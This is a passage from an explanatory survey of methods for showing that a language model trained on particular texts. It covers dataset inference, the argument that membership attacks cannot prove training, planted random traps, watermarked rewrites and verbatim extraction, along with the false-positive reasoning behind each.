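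CoDeC gave high scores to both training and held-out texts, so it could detect that a model had learned a kind of text but not which texts it had trained on.

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, use synthetic non-members to estimate what share of a collection a developer used. They make altered versions of the owner's images with a different type of image generator from the one under test. They also pass the original images through part of the same generator they used to make the altered versions, so that both sets carry the same artificial marks. They then estimate the mixture of member and non-member scores that best explains the scores of the owner's images. For one model, their estimates from 1,000 images missed the true share by an average of 0.058. They tested only image generators, and it isn't obvious how to give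 an author's text and its synthetic copies the same artificial marks without changing the wording.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's written responses. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of a dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest, which should be more if the model had already trained on the dataset. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to limit the share of non-members among the texts it flags. It uses conformal p-values, which rank a text's score among those of known non-members. These p-values are reliable only if the text would be interchangeable with those non-members had the model not trained on it, so the comparison set still has to match the texts being tested.

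### Can a membership attack prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no membership attack on ordinary text, including dataset inference, can prove that a commercial model trained on that text, however good the attack becomes. Their argument has four premises.

**Proof requires a low false positive rate.** An accuser has to show that the model would probably not have behaved as it did without training on the text. Many civil cases are decided on which account is more likely, so a weak attack could still add to other evidence, such as web crawler logs, but only if its error rate is known. If an attack flags 2% of members and 4% of non-members, a positive result halves the odds of membership.

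**The false positive rate must come from models trained without the text.** For a text x, Zhang and colleagues define it as

FPR = the probability that x is flagged by a model trained on the same data without x

Testing one model on many other texts measures the attack's false positive rate on those texts, which can differ from its rate on a document x. Suppose half of all models trained without x give it a loss of 0, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags those other texts, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but its rate on x is 50%.

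Zhang and colleagues accept an error rate averaged over texts, rather than over retrained models, if the accuser drew the text at random from a set of alternatives before publishing it. The chosen text is then no more likely than the alternatives to score highly on a model that never trained on it. With a large collection of texts, the model's behaviour on any one of them also matters less. But the owner of an ordinary article didn't choose it at random, and the error rate for that article may differ from the average.

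**The accuser can't obtain such models.** They don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and training another large model would cost too much. These obstacles are practical and don't apply in every case. Researchers can retrain small models, as Hayes and colleagues did thousands of times. A developer could also train small models with and without a disputed collection, though a much larger commercial model might behave differently.

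**Known non-members can't replace those models.** Texts written after the training data ends introduce a distribution shift. The accuser can reduce it by comparing texts from just before and just after that date, but can then test only the texts from just before. The developer may have collected that source much earlier, so that none of those texts are members. Reported cut-off dates can also be wrong.

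Unpublished drafts have a different problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still predict the Harry Potter version better than the Leo Osborne version. To estimate the false positive rate correctly, someone would have to rewrite every mention of Harry Potter on the web and retrain the model.

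This objection is strongest for famous works. Few people quote an obscure newsletter, and its owner could search for quotations and leave those passages out of the test. The comparison set also doesn't need to be perfect if the signal is much stronger than any plausible bias. Puerto and colleagues argue similarly, presenting their AUC of 0.993 on fine-tuning data as a reply to Zhang and colleagues. But they measured it with known members and non-members, and someone accusing a commercial developer has no such labels. For pre-training data, the signal is often so weak that a bias matters even if it would produce an AUC of only 0.51 or 0.52 by itself, and nobody has shown how to rule out biases that small in ordinary text.

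The argument therefore holds for most ordinary documents in the pre-training data of a closed model. Membership scores can still be a reason to investigate further, and Zhang and colleagues themselves endorse membership attacks for testing privacy defences, where researchers control the training data.

### Planting random text

Owners can avoid the problem by adding random text to their documents before publication. Suppose a publisher hides a random nine-digit number in the code of a web page. Later, it computes the model's loss on that number and on 999 other random numbers. If the model never trained on the hidden number, that number has only a 0.1% chance of having the lowest loss of the 1,000, whatever else the model trained on.

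More generally, if the owner draws the planted text from a set X of equally likely candidates and accuses the developer when it ranks among the top k, then

FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. The proof is short. For any fixed model, at most k candidates can rank among the top k, so a random draw lands on one of them with a probability of at most k/|X|. The owner doesn't need to know the training data or retrain the model. They do need to be able to prove that they drew the text at random, for example by depositing a record of the draw with a third party. The planted text must also be something that nobody else would copy or write about.

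Making the model remember the trap is the harder part. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted random sequences as traps into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. For long sequences repeated many times, the attack's AUC was 0.75. Under the two-curve model, an attack with that AUC detects only about 9% of traps at a false positive rate of 1%, so a single trap would usually prove nothing.

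An owner can do much better by planting several traps. With 20 independent traps that are each this detectable, averaging their scores would reveal training about 97% of the time at the same false positive rate. Here the square-root rule helps the owner, because the planted text is chosen at random and so doesn't differ systematically from the alternatives.

Traps have practical limits. Developers who remove repeated passages may delete the traps too, although varying the wording slightly helps them survive. Shilov and colleagues add that quality filters might remove some traps, and that a determined developer could search for them. A trap may also spoil the text for readers unless the owner hides it in the page's code. Traps don't help with work that is already online.

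### Watermarked rewrites

A watermark spreads the random signal through the whole text. In a common design, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model rewrites the text with slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text should also favour green words. Because the key is random, the owner can calculate how often such a preference would arise by chance.

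Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected training when as little as 5% of the training text carried a watermark. That share may be realistic for fine-tuning, but hardly any owner controls 5% of a pre-training corpus. They also give an example of a passage with 28 green words where a human writer would be expected to use about 9, which would happen by chance with a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. That probability shows that the passage carries the watermark, but doesn't by itself show that a model trained on it.

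*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a test that works with a much smaller share. The owner makes several watermarked rewrites of each text, publishes one and keeps the others private, then compares the model's predictions on the published and private versions. Because all the versions have the same content, the comparison removes much of what makes single documents hard to judge.

In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia 1B further on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text, including 105,000 tokens of rewritten research abstracts. The test detected the abstracts with a statistically significant p-value, even though they made up only about 0.003% of the data. It also detected articles from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. Because these texts were added in a later round of training, they may have left a stronger trace than they would in a full pre-training run.

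To meet the standard that Zhang and colleagues set, the owner has to choose the published version at random. If they publish the best rewrite, a model may assign it a higher probability than the others without having trained on it. Quotations can spread the published wording to other sites, so a positive result might only show that the developer trained on those sites. Authors also have to let a machine rewrite their work, which may be harder for a novelist to accept than for a benchmark's creators.

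### Extracting the text word for word

An owner who didn't plant anything can try to make the model reproduce the text. Zhang and colleagues say that plaintiffs in existing lawsuits typically rely on this kind of evidence. If the owner tries |P| prompts and there are |U| plausible and equally likely continuations, the chance that a model reproduces the right one without having trained on it is roughly

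FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

With 100 prompts and a million plausible continuations, the probability of a chance match is at most about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, and they are never all equally likely. But a long, distinctive passage has so many plausible continuations after a short prompt that a chance match is very unlikely. A chance match is more likely for a simple number sequence. A correct summary of a book is also weak evidence that the model trained on the book, because it may have learned the plot from Wikipedia.

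Extraction shows that a model learned a text's wording, but not which source the wording came from. Retraining experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that near-copies of a text can be enough for a model to reproduce it. A model could therefore reproduce a newspaper article word for word even if its developer never collected the article from the newspaper's own website. This may matter less to a copyright holder than to someone trying to prove that a developer broke into a private archive.

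A failed extraction is very weak evidence that a text was not in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found almost no chance of extracting even the texts that their attack rated most likely to be members.
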